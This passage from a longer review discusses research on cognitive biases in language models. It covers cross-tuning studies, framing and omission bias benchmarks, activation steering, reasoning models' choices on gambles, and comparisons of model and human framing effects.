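Itzhak and colleagues tested whether a tuned model's biases depend more on its base model or on its tuning data. They tuned OLMo and T5 each on its own instruction data and on the other's, a procedure they call cross-tuning. OLMo's data was Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations between users and assistants. T5's was Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format.

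They ran each of the four combinations three times, each time with a different random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. They tested the resulting 12 tuned models on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' collection of managers' decisions. The table gives the framing scores.

| Base model | Tuned on Tulu-2, three runs | Tuned on Flan, three runs | Original tuned model |
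|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 | 0.35 (Tulu-2) |
| T5 | 0.14, 0.22, 0.04 | −0.06, 0.09, 0.29 | 0.44 (Flan) |

The difference in framing bias between OLMo and T5 may come from the lighter tuning that Itzhak and colleagues used as much as from pretraining. Their OLMo models averaged about 0.5 on either dataset and their T5 models about 0.1, which suggests that the base model matters much more than the data. But Google's original tuned T5 (last column) scored 0.44, higher than the original OLMo model and about four times the average of the T5 models that Itzhak and colleagues tuned on the same kind of data. To save computing power, they had trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

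Their main evidence covers all 32 biases together. They treated each model's scores as a point and measured how well the points grouped by base model or by tuning data. One measure, the silhouette score, runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie close to their own group and far from the other. It was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. Grouping by base model also scored higher than grouping by tuning data, 0.096 to 0.014, for six models that other people had made by fully tuning Llama 2 and Mistral, two open models with 7 billion parameters each.

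The base model is therefore the better predictor of a tuned model's biases, but a weak one, because a silhouette score of 0.1 means the groups overlap heavily.

Random seeds explain some of the overlap. Omission bias is not among the 32 biases, and the closest one on the list is status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Three runs of OLMo on the same data, differing only in the seed, gave status quo scores of −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. On average, bias scores varied only slightly more between seeds than knowledge scores did, but some individual biases changed direction. Cheung and colleagues compared one chat model with one base model, so the difference they found could be partly due to chance in a single training run. Chance seems unlikely to explain all of it, because they had found omission bias in chat models from three companies.

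### How pretraining and tuning can both matter

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases and that tuning makes minor adjustments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that tuning for chat introduces or amplifies biases. Both can be right because their experiments make different comparisons.

Comparing the 12 cross-tuned models with each other shows whether the choice of tuning data matters, but it would miss any effect common to both datasets because all 12 had been tuned. In these invented scores, all of the bias appears during tuning.

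| Base model | Before tuning | After tuning on dataset 1 | After tuning on dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The tuned models group clearly by base model, as in the cross-tuning study, yet neither base model showed any bias. Itzhak and colleagues explain this by distinguishing latent bias, which a model acquires in pretraining, from observed bias, which appears in its answers. In their account, tuning turns latent bias into observed bias. They infer the latent bias from how the tuned models group and don't measure it inside the base models, so the base models might instead differ in how readily they acquire a new bias during tuning.

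The kinds of tuning also differ. Flan and Tulu-2 contain instructions and responses, and the study didn't vary preference tuning, whereas Meta's chat model had both instruction and preference tuning. Itzhak and colleagues' result therefore doesn't settle whether a bias like Llama's lean towards "no" comes from training on raters' preferences.

### Reducing framing sensitivity without retraining

If tuning doesn't remove framing effects, researchers can try to suppress them in the finished model. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose VALIGN in *Framing Matters* and describe it as value alignment. Unlike preference tuning, it involves no training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

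The researchers first built a benchmark, FRAGILE, from 24,070 scenarios, including moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. A model chooses between two options and then sees the scenario again with new wording designed to pull it away from its choice. The rewording may emphasise values that favour the other option, describe the other option's effects as immediate and the chosen one's as distant, or make the other option more vivid. The flip rate is the share of choices that change.

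Rewording the moral dilemmas to emphasise other values changed 33% to 43% of choices, depending on the model, while paraphrases that kept the emphasis changed 12% to 14%. Across all four subjects, vivid wording changed no more choices than paraphrasing did. The three models in the main tests were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so instruction tuning had not made their choices stable.

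Not all of these flips are errors. In one example, an option to fund a community's "immediate needs" becomes long-term funding for its "enduring needs". The rewording was meant to change only the emphasis, but a careful person could support one version and oppose the other. FRAGILE's descriptions are less strictly equivalent than the "saved" and "die" versions of the disease problem. Hwang and colleagues did use another model to check that the rewritten scenarios kept the facts, and three human readers broadly agreed with its scores.

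VALIGN changes a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. It works in three steps:

- Ask the model what values guide its decisions, and record the hidden state as a direction, *w*.
- Compare hidden states for plain and reworded scenarios, and find the four directions, *v*₁ to *v*₄, along which time and vividness wording move them most.
- When the model makes a decision, tell it to rely on its core values, push its hidden state towards *w*, and remove the part that lies along the four directions.

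If *h* is the original hidden state and α sets the strength of the push, the new state is *h*′ = *h*\* − Σ(*h*\*·*v*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ, where *h*\* = *h* + α*w*. For example, if *h*\* is (3, 4) and the only direction to remove is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The method removes everything along that direction, including both what the wording added and anything else the model had stored there.

The table shows flip rates averaged over all wording types. For the middle column, models received only a general instruction in the system prompt to rely on values.

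| Model | Unmodified | Instruction alone | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

VALIGN reduced flips in all three models, but the instruction accounts for almost all of the improvement in Qwen. Changing the hidden states clearly helped Llama, though the push towards the model's own values helped only with value-laden wording. Removing that push raised Llama's flip rate on such wording from 12.8% to 28.7% but slightly lowered its rates on time and vividness wording.

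A model that flips less often may still react to the wording. In Llama, VALIGN cut flips caused by time wording from 30.2% to 13.3%, but the average distance between the model's answer probabilities for the plain and reworded scenarios fell only from 0.283 to 0.263. In many of the prevented flips, a small shift in probability had probably been enough to reverse the choice.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark consists mostly of choices between two options, although they also ran a small test with three. They compare tuned models with and without VALIGN rather than base models with tuned ones, so their results can't show whether the sensitivity came from pretraining or tuning.

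### Does preference tuning make models more human-like?

Bini and colleagues found more human-like preferences in newer models and suggested preference tuning as the cause. This is plausible, since human raters may reward answers that match their own leanings. Cheung and colleagues' comparison partly supports this explanation, because chat tuning gave Llama an omission bias, which people also have.

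However, chat models resemble people only loosely. They show more omission bias than people do, and three of the four large models that Bini and colleagues tested reversed their choice on the gain-loss pair far more uniformly than people do. If tuning produced these results, it exaggerated a human tendency without reproducing the variety of human answers.

Other evidence goes against this idea. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large comparison of models. To simulate people, its researchers recommend base models, or models trained specifically to simulate behaviour, over ordinary assistants. Centaur, which was trained on human choices, matched people much better than the assistant models did, even on tasks outside its training. This suggests that training on human choices makes a model more human-like, while training it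 to be a helpful assistant can make it less so.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested 52 models on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Closed models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters were relatively close to human judgements, but updating a model did not necessarily bring it closer. An update can change the pretraining data as well as the tuning, so this result is stronger evidence against a general trend towards human-like judgement than against preference tuning as a cause of it.

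A direct test would start with one base model, give every copy the same instruction tuning, and add preference tuning to only some of them. It would use several seeds and ask about gains and losses in separate conversations. None of these studies did that, so Bini and colleagues' suggestion remains a guess. For omission bias, it also needs to allow that tuning can make the bias stronger than it is in people.

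### Which biases shrink

The best-known example of a shrinking bias is the drop in intuitive errors on reasoning puzzles from text-davinci-003, which made the most of these errors, to ChatGPT. Text-davinci-003 was already tuned, so this isn't a comparison of a model before and after tuning. The drop shows that later training and capability together removed a mistake that earlier tuning had left in place or made worse.

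Training can reward the correct answer to a puzzle, but tuning increased bias in the most direct test on moral dilemmas. Tuning therefore probably removes errors that a rater can see in a single answer, while leaving or adding inconsistencies that appear only when two answers are compared.

Tuning can also push related biases in opposite directions, so the conclusion depends on which bias a researcher measures. In OLMo, tuning moved the bias on valid arguments away from the human pattern, from 0.04 to −0.32, but it created a strong human-like bias on invalid arguments, which rose from 0.00 to 0.53.

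## Reasoning training and prompts that ask for deliberation

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers. If training mainly removes errors that a rater can see in a single answer, reasoning training should help with gambles in which one option pays more on average, but it may not help when the average payoffs are equal and only the wording differs. The claim that reasoning models are insensitive to gain and loss wording comes from the study most relevant to this prediction, but that study's gain and loss questions don't describe the same outcomes.

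### Twenty models, 360 people and three pairs of gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same money gambles to 20 models and 360 Americans. The models were seven widely used ones from major developers, seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and six versions of the open model Olmo 3 saved partway through its tuning. The researchers also compared the choices with those of an imaginary agent that always picks the option with the higher expected payoff.

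The experiment used three pairs of gambles, each once with amounts to win and once with the same amounts to lose.

| Option A | Option B | Average payoff, A and B | Better option as a gain | Better option as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 | A | B |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 | A | B |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 | B | A |

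Ge and colleagues also varied the order of the options, the explanation they asked for and the way they described each gamble. Some questions stated the probabilities, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from which the model had to infer the probabilities. This made 324 questions, and each model answered every question ten times.

The study compared two respondents by correlating, across questions, the share of times each picked a given option. A correlation of 1 means the shares rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

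The three leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) correlated with the payoff maximiser at 0.86 to 1. The four leading conversational models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5) all correlated below 0.5. The correlation for human participants was 0.14, probably because the researchers chose gambles that tend to draw people away from the option with the higher average payoff.

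None of the seven models resembled people closely. Claude Haiku 4.5 came nearest, with a correlation of 0.42, and the reasoning models resembled people less than the conversational ones did. Reasoning training therefore seems to move models towards calculation and away from human choices, at least in choices about money.

### Reversed outcomes, not reworded ones

Ge and colleagues report that reasoning models are insensitive to gain and loss framing, but their test turns gains into losses. This changes the outcomes, so the test can't show whether a model's choices stay the same when only the wording changes. In the second pair, for example, a payoff maximiser takes the gamble when the amounts are gains and refuses it when they are losses.

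Their measure of frame consistency allows for this. If *p* is the share of times a respondent picks a given option, the score for one pair is

1 − |*p*(gain) − (1 − *p*(loss))|

and the researchers average it over all the questions. Suppose a model takes the 80% chance of 5,000 in 90% of runs when it is a gain and in 20% when it is a loss. The score is 1 − |0.9 − 0.8|, or 0.9. The measure therefore rewards a respondent for switching options when the sign changes.

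It also gives odd results for some simple respondents.

| Respondent | Takes the gamble, gain | Takes the gamble, loss | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximiser | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Coin tosser | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always takes the certain amount | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always picks the first option, with the gamble first | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Someone who dislikes risk could reasonably take the certain amount both times, yet would score zero. A model that always picks the first option also scores zero, although neither the wording nor the sign affects it. Ge and colleagues found that option order strongly influenced the conversational models, so some of what they describe as sensitivity to framing in those models may be a tendency to choose options by their position.

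The measure also helps to explain why people seemed much less sensitive to framing than conversational models, a result that surprised the researchers. The usual human pattern of caution over gains and risk-taking over losses scores well on this measure, as does a group that splits evenly. The human participants were close to random on the loss questions.

The formula would give the wrong result for the disease problem, where the two versions do describe the same outcomes. In the 1981 study, 28% of students took the gamble under the "saved" wording and 78% under the "die" wording, so they would score 0.94. A respondent who made the same choice every time, as invariance requires, would score zero.

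The experiment does show that reasoning models follow expected payoffs whether the amounts are gains or losses. That ability would not help them choose in the disease problem, because its two options save the same number of people on average.

### What separates reasoning models from conversational ones

Some open models come in a conversational and a reasoning version, which makes the effect of reasoning training easier to see. Ge and colleagues studied three such pairs and fitted a version of prospect theory to each model's choices. One of the theory's parameters measures decisiveness, or how reliably a model picks the option with the higher fitted value. A value near zero means the choices are almost random, and the researchers capped the parameter at 1,000.

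| Model | Conversational version, gains / losses | Reasoning version, gains / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 57 / 0.01 | 1,000 / 403 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 56 / 0.01 | 726 / 1,000 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 215 / 121 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

These figures are for gambles with stated probabilities. In every pair, the reasoning version was more decisive and its choices were closer to those of a payoff maximiser. In gambles over losses, two of the conversational models chose almost at random, as the human participants did. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is the main difference between the two kinds of model.

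They tested Olmo after supervised training on example responses, after direct preference optimisation (a form of preference tuning), and after reinforcement learning. They saw no systematic effect from the last two stages. In the conversational Olmo, for example, decisiveness over gains was 309 before preference tuning and 320 after it. They suggest that the two versions diverge during the supervised stage.

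This is the closest so far to a direct test of Bini and colleagues' suggestion that preference tuning makes models' preferences more human-like, and the results don't support it. However, the test covers only one model family and three pairs of gambles. In one large exception, the smaller reasoning Olmo's decisiveness over gains rose from about 22 to the cap of 1,000 after preference tuning when the gambles appeared as past payoffs.

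Ge and colleagues report that the conversational Olmo's supervised training also built on the reasoning version's. If so, the model had already learned from reasoning examples and lost the behaviour when its developers tuned it to answer directly. Whether a model reasons at length before it answers may then matter as much as whether its training included mathematics.

Among the open models, larger ones generally matched both human choices and the payoff maximiser's more closely than smaller ones did. This is possible because the two sets of choices were nearly unrelated. A small model that answers partly at random, or by position, will correlate poorly with both. Removing that noise would raise both correlations without the model acquiring any human bias, just as better comprehension can widen a framing gap. The evidence on size is also limited, because only the Olmo reasoning models came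 in two sizes (7 and 32 billion parameters) from the same generation.

The reasoning models' steadiness depended partly on how the question was presented. When the gambles were shown as past payoffs, every leading model's choices became less like a payoff maximiser's and more like people's. The shift was modest for the leading reasoning models but large for the leading conversational models and the smaller open reasoning models.

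Most models also came closer to the payoff maximiser when they had to explain their choice in one sentence, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of that gain. The prompts asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, which suggests that many models chose first and justified the choice afterwards. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the order matters, but work on moral dilemmas suggests that it does.

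### Deliberation prompts and omission bias

Lee and colleagues tried four deliberation prompts on OMIT, their set of paired moral dilemmas in which "no" always means doing nothing. In the baseline, the eight models answered "yes" or "no" immediately. The prompts were as follows:

- Think step by step, then answer.
- State a general moral principle in one sentence, without mentioning the specific action, and then apply it.
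- Give a tentative answer, make the strongest case for the opposite answer in one sentence, and then answer again.
- Give a tentative answer, imagine the same situation with the default reversed, and then answer the original question again.

The table gives the average rates over the eight models.

| Prompt | Omission bias | Action bias | Frame-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0.300 | 0.062 | 0.637 |
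| Reasoning first | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.717 |
| Principle first | 0.207 | 0.111 | 0.682 |
| Arguing the opposite | 0.404 | 0.053 | 0.543 |
| Imagining the reversed case | 0.567 | 0.013 | 0.420 |

Reasoning before answering lowered omission bias in all eight models, and imagining the reversed case raised it in all eight. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the lowest omission bias at baseline, went from 0.063 to 0.683 under the reversed-case prompt. This failure is striking because the prompt asks the model to consider the comparison that would expose its inconsistency.

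The average for the principle-first prompt obscures a large increase in omission bias in one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.491 to 0.896. Across the other seven models, average omission bias fell from 0.27 to 0.11, about the same as with reasoning first.

Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to when the model commits to an answer. A model may immediately lean towards "no" when faced with a hard dilemma. If the prompt asks for a tentative answer, the model writes down that "no" and may then defend it in its later reasoning. If the model first works out what matters morally, it can apply the same judgement to both frames, answering "yes" in one and "no" in the other.

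In one of their examples, a doctor knows that a colleague is illegally giving vital medicine to poor patients for free. When Llama 3.1 70B answered immediately, it would not report the colleague, but it also would not withdraw a report that was about to go in. When it reasoned first, it gave weight to the patients' need for the medicine in both frames, so it still declined to report the colleague but chose to withdraw the report.

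The evidence for this account is only suggestive, because both harmful prompts asked for a tentative answer and also made the model consider the other side, which might raise doubt and push it towards inaction. Lee and colleagues didn't run the same prompts without the tentative answer, which would help to separate the two explanations.

Their check of the reasoning also gives the account mixed support. They examined 517 cases in which a model had answered "no" twice at baseline and then received the reasoning-first prompt. The model became consistent in 270 cases, still answered "no" twice in 174, and answered "yes" twice in 73. Words such as "duty" or "moral principle", or the name of an ethical theory, appeared in 61% of the cases that became consistent, 62% of those that switched to "yes" twice, and 45% of those that didn't change. Mentioning principles was therefore associated with changing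 answers, but not particularly with becoming consistent.

Asking models to reason first cut omission bias by 16 percentage points on average but raised consistency by only 8, because action bias, which is just as inconsistent, rose by the other 8. The prompts therefore helped half as much as the drop in omission bias suggests. The 73 cases above can't account for all of the rise in action bias, so some of it came from dilemmas on which a model had previously been consistent. Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent of the eight models at baseline, but its consistency fell from 0.844 to 0.748 when it reasoned first.

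### More thinking did not mean less bias

Users can set roughly how long a reasoning model thinks, so researchers can test whether more thinking reduces bias. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, did this with 30 scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' collection of managers' decisions, five for each of six biases. The study tested seven models from four companies, with at least one comparison per family between a model that thinks and one that doesn't. Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens and ran each combination ten times.

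The limits turned out to be a poor guide to how much the models thought.

| Model | Average tokens used at limits of 1,024 / 4,096 / 8,192 |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 / 575 / 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 / 118 / 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 / 1,605 / 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (thinking version) | 1,321 / 1,440 / 1,436 |

GPT-5.1 thought for about the same time at every token limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often ignored the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore analysed the number of tokens each model used, not the number requested. A study that reports only the requested limits could easily present three nearly identical conditions as different amounts of reasoning.

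Averaged over the six biases, the reasoning versions had slightly higher bias scores than their counterparts in all four families, by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could be chance. No model's bias reliably fell as it thought for longer. The cleanest comparisons are for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which each answered with thinking on and off. For the other two families, Kraishan had to use a sibling model as the version without thinking, and the sibling may differ in other ways.

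Framing shifted all seven models' answers in the opposite direction to people's, by an average of 0.336 of the answer scale, or about two steps on a seven-point scale. Kraishan suggests that heavy preference tuning may have pushed the models past neutrality, and argues that chance in the choice of scenarios wouldn't shift every model the same way. But all seven models saw the same five framing scenarios, so a quirk in those scenarios, or in how the benchmark scores them, could affect every model alike. Five scenarios about business decisions are also weak evidence for a general claim about framing, and weaker evidence for a claim about moral choices.

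The null result on thinking time is harder to dismiss because it covers all 30 scenarios. But the range of thinking time was narrow, with no model averaging more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario, so we don't know whether much longer reasoning would help.

Reasoning can improve answers to framing questions that have a correct answer. Kraishan reports that Knipper and colleagues found two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing better than other models but did no better on the other biases. Arithmetic is enough to answer the study's question about two surgeons.

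### The same probability as success or failure

Chatbot users are more likely to ask whether to have a treatment that works 60% of the time, or fails 40% of the time, than to ask about sure and risky programmes for 600 people. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models give the same advice under both descriptions. The two descriptions give the same information, so this tests invariance, unlike changing a question from winning money to losing it.

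The study's 240 scenarios covered health, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. Each appeared with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success, worded as either the chance of success or the chance of not succeeding. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action and gave scores for risk and confidence.

The advice changed with the wording in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. It flipped between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of comparisons, so a study that counted only complete reversals would have missed nearly all of the changes. Almost all the others were into or out of "uncertain". Between the success wording and the failure wording, the advice went from "uncertain" to "no" in 1,301 comparisons and from "yes" to "uncertain" in 681. The failure wording therefore mostly shifted the advice away from acting.

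| Model | Comparisons in which the advice changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 21.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the reasoning models that followed expected payoffs closely in the money gambles, yet its advice changed slightly more often than GPT-4.1-mini's. The seven models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of reasoning training, but doing well on gambles doesn't guarantee stable advice.

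Random variation between runs doesn't explain the changes. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and gave each one to three models three times. Answers to the same wording differed in 7.1% of comparisons, and answers to different wordings differed in 34.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on this smaller set, changing its advice 14.1% of the time.

They then tried two remedies on the same 32 scenarios. In the first, they told the model to work out the complementary probability and base its advice on the underlying odds, which reduced changes in advice from 34.2% to 22.8%. In the second, they put both probabilities into the question in a standard form, so the model always read, in effect, that the treatment had a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of not working. This reduced changes to 6.7%, about the level of ordinary randomness.

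The second remedy resembles Druckman's experiment, in which the framing effect disappeared when he told people both how many would be saved and how many would die. It works partly by removing most of the framing before the models see it, which makes the two prompts nearly alike. The models themselves haven't become less sensitive to framing. The remedy is still useful in systems that give advice, because software can rewrite a probability before passing the question to the model.

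The weaker remedy, in which the models had to supply the missing half themselves, is more informative about deliberation. Two-thirds of the changes remained. Information cards also left much of the framing effect in place in Chandramouli and Gernand's scenario about lives.

Zhang and colleagues point out that consistent advice can still be bad. Most of their scenarios have no agreed right answer, so their test can't show whether a model's advice was better under one wording than the other.

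### Steady choices and shifting probabilities

Counting a model's choices can miss a framing effect that shifts its probabilities without changing its choice. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that makes quick decisions for other software. Jev returns the option it rates most probable and a probability for every option, rather than text, so a researcher can detect such shifts.

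Jev answered the classic choice between a certain and a risky outcome 500 times with gain wording and 500 times with loss wording. It chose the certain option every time under gain wording and 97% of the time under loss wording. The framing gap is 3 percentage points, compared with 50 among the students tested in 1981, so by the usual measure Jev has almost no framing effect.

The probabilities behind those choices moved much more, with the loss wording raising the probability of the risky option by an average of 34.3 points. Jev's confidence score for a choice between two options is twice the higher probability minus one. It fell from about 90% under the gain wording to between 16% and 25% under the loss wording, so the probability of the risky option must have risen from roughly 5% to roughly 40%. The choice stayed the same because Jev outputs whichever option is above 50%. If it had chosen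 at random according to these probabilities, the framing gap would have been about 34 points, larger than the 22 points typical of people.

The effect changed direction in an edited scenario. Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses, but the loss wording lowered the probability of the risky option by 10.7 points. One original and one edited scenario are too few to show which result is typical, but they do show that wording can shift the model's probabilities substantially in either direction without changing its choice.

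The same thing may have happened in other studies that record only choices. Llama 3 70B, for example, had a gap of zero on Bini and colleagues' gain-loss pair. Its probabilities may have been equally steady, or the wording may have shifted them without changing either answer. Reasoning models' choices are especially hard to interpret because they are so uniform.

A shift in probability can have practical effects even when the model's preferred answer stays the same. Imperatrice and colleagues describe a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the model gives that option a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes it to a person. If a change in wording moves the probability from 83% to 77%, the request goes to a person.

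## Whether models respond to framing as people do

Researchers often call a model's framing effect "human-like", a term that can mean four things:

- Same direction: wording that makes people more cautious also makes the model more cautious.
- Same amount: the model's framing gap is about as large as people's.
- Same items: wording moves the model most in the scenarios where it moves people most.
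- Same reason: the model responds to the wording because of whatever makes people respond to it.

The first three can come apart, as in these invented framing gaps, in percentage points.

| Respondent | Disease | Savings | Crops | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 25 | 10 | 28 |
| Model X | 10 | 25 | 50 | 28 |
| Model Y | 100 | 50 | 20 | 57 |

Framing shifts both models' choices in the same direction as people's. Model X's average shift matches the human average, but it reacts to different scenarios than people do. Model Y reacts to the same scenarios as people, but twice as strongly. Matching the direction is the easiest way to resemble people, because a model that reacts to wording at all can shift in only one of two directions.

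### Product reviews with an added clause

Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) compared eleven models with people in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*. They used WildFrame, a set of 1,000 sentences from Amazon reviews, half clearly positive and half clearly negative. GPT-4 extended each sentence with a clause of the opposite sentiment, such as a complaint about quality after praise for a low price. Five crowd workers and the models then judged whether each extended sentence was positive or negative overall.

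People and models were both more easily swayed when a positive clause followed a negative sentence than when a negative clause followed a positive one. GPT-4o was the only model that didn't show this asymmetry.

To see whether the same items sway models and people, Lior and colleagues correlated the share of people who sided with the added clause in each sentence with each model's answers. The correlation was at least 0.52 for every model. It was lowest for GPT-3.5 (0.52) and GPT-4o (0.57), while GPT-5-mini reached 0.61, about the same as several small open models.

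A correlation of 0.52 means that the two sets of answers share only about 27% of their variation, but with only five raters per sentence, even a perfect model would score below 1. If the true share of people siding with the clause were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a model that knew every share exactly would correlate with the average of five votes at only about 0.85. The models are therefore somewhat more human-like than the raw figures suggest.

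In the Llama and Mistral families, larger models responded to framing more like people did, but in the Gemma family they responded less like them. The three GPT models moved closer to people's responses with each release. Lior and colleagues suggest that preference tuning may be one reason, but three closed models are too few to test that.

Where GPT-5-mini disagreed with people, it apparently gave more weight than they did to concrete complaints and less to consoling thoughts. When a reviewer loved a product but found it too expensive, all five people called the sentence positive and the model called it negative. When a sentence about the trauma of childhood abuse ended with a thought about resilience, people tended to call it positive and the model called it negative.

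The clause that WildFrame adds also gives the reader new information, so a reader can reasonably change their verdict without violating invariance. WildFrame shows that models weigh mixed reviews somewhat as people do, but it is only weak evidence about how they choose when the same deaths are described in two ways.

### Surgery described by survival or by mortality

The most quoted comparison of the size of framing effects in models and people is medical. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, had GPT-4 make recommendations as 500 invented clinicians of varying specialty, experience, gender and location. GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery 75% of the time when the case gave survival statistics and 12% of the time when it gave mortality statistics. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*,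 compares this gap of 63 percentage points with a gap of 34 points among physicians in earlier research.

The scenario comes from McNeil and colleagues' *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), in which 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Out of 100 patients given each treatment, 10 die during surgery and none during radiation, but within five years 66 of the surgery patients and 78 of the radiation patients have died.

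People choose surgery more often under the survival wording, even though it carries the immediate risk. In the disease problem, the positive wording pushed them towards the safe option. GPT-4 shifted the same way as people on the surgery problem too, so a habit of caution about gains can't explain its behaviour here. It may have avoided whichever treatment the text linked most closely with death.

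Whether GPT-4's gap is larger than people's depends on which group of people it is compared with. In *Numbers do not add up!*, Macchi and Zulato (2021) reran the 1982 problem with students in Milan. *Puzzle*, a web page that retells a version of the experiment with surgeons, gives figures that match the 34-point gap.

| Respondents | Choose surgery, survival wording | Choose surgery, mortality wording | Gap |
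|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 participants overall | 75% | 58% | 17 |
| Surgeons, as retold in *Puzzle* | 84% | 50% | 34 |
| Milan students, first study | 81% | 20% | 61 |
| Milan students, second study | 64% | 22% | 42 |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 12% | 63 |

GPT-4's gap is almost four times that of the 1982 participants and about the same as that of the first group of students. The two student studies used the same wording, but their results differ by 19 points. GPT-4's gap may be larger than that of physicians, but these figures don't establish that it is larger than that of people in general.

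Results from one model also may not hold for others. Wang and Redelmeier also tested Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Petrova reports that it showed no framing effect on the surgery problem and that some of its other biases were the opposite of people's. Both models are now several generations old.

### Added context in moral dilemmas

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested what happens when a dilemma gains a morally relevant detail. They started from MoralChoice, the collection that Lee and colleagues used to build OMIT. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped hostages and killing its leader is the only way to save them. The added detail could be of three kinds:

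- consequences, which spell out the benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing a greater loss of life
- emotion, which describes the victims' suffering vividly
- relationship, which replaces strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family

One study gave each version of its scenarios to 22 tuned models 60 times, varying the question format and the order of the options, and measured how much more often a model chose to break the rule. Nearly all the models chose to break it more often, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, people's choices shifted in the same direction by similar amounts.

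People shifted by 12.2 points for details about relationships, 10.5 for emotion and 8.3 for consequences. On average, models shifted most for consequences and least for relationships, although a few, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, reacted more to emotion and relationships.

The order of the human results is uncertain. If the survey spread people evenly over the four versions, each version of each scenario had about 33 respondents, or about 660 answers per version across all scenarios. The 4-point difference between relationship and consequences would then have a standard error of nearly 3 points, so a larger survey might reverse their order.

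The small sample also weakens the comparison of individual scenarios, since with only 20 of them a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance. GPT-4o-mini's answers fell into the same broad category as people's (break the rule, keep it or ambiguous) on 65% of the unmodified scenarios, and its shifts correlated with people's at 0.28 to 0.50. OpenHermes, a tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, matched people on only 35% of the unmodified scenarios, but its shifts for consequences and emotion correlated with theirs at 0.52 and 0.61. Even with this uncertainty, agreement with people on the unmodified scenarios clearly does not guarantee that a model's answers will shift where theirs do.

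Sauter and Schirmer found no shared trend across model generations. Added context affected newer Llama and DeepSeek models more than their predecessors, but affected newer OpenAI and Anthropic models less.

### Small changes that should matter

Models that respond to wording as people do should also respond to small changes in wording that change the facts. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies and altered a few words, sometimes a single letter, to change the meaning. They had 374 Americans rate either the originals or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions, ten times each.

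| Change to the scenario | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
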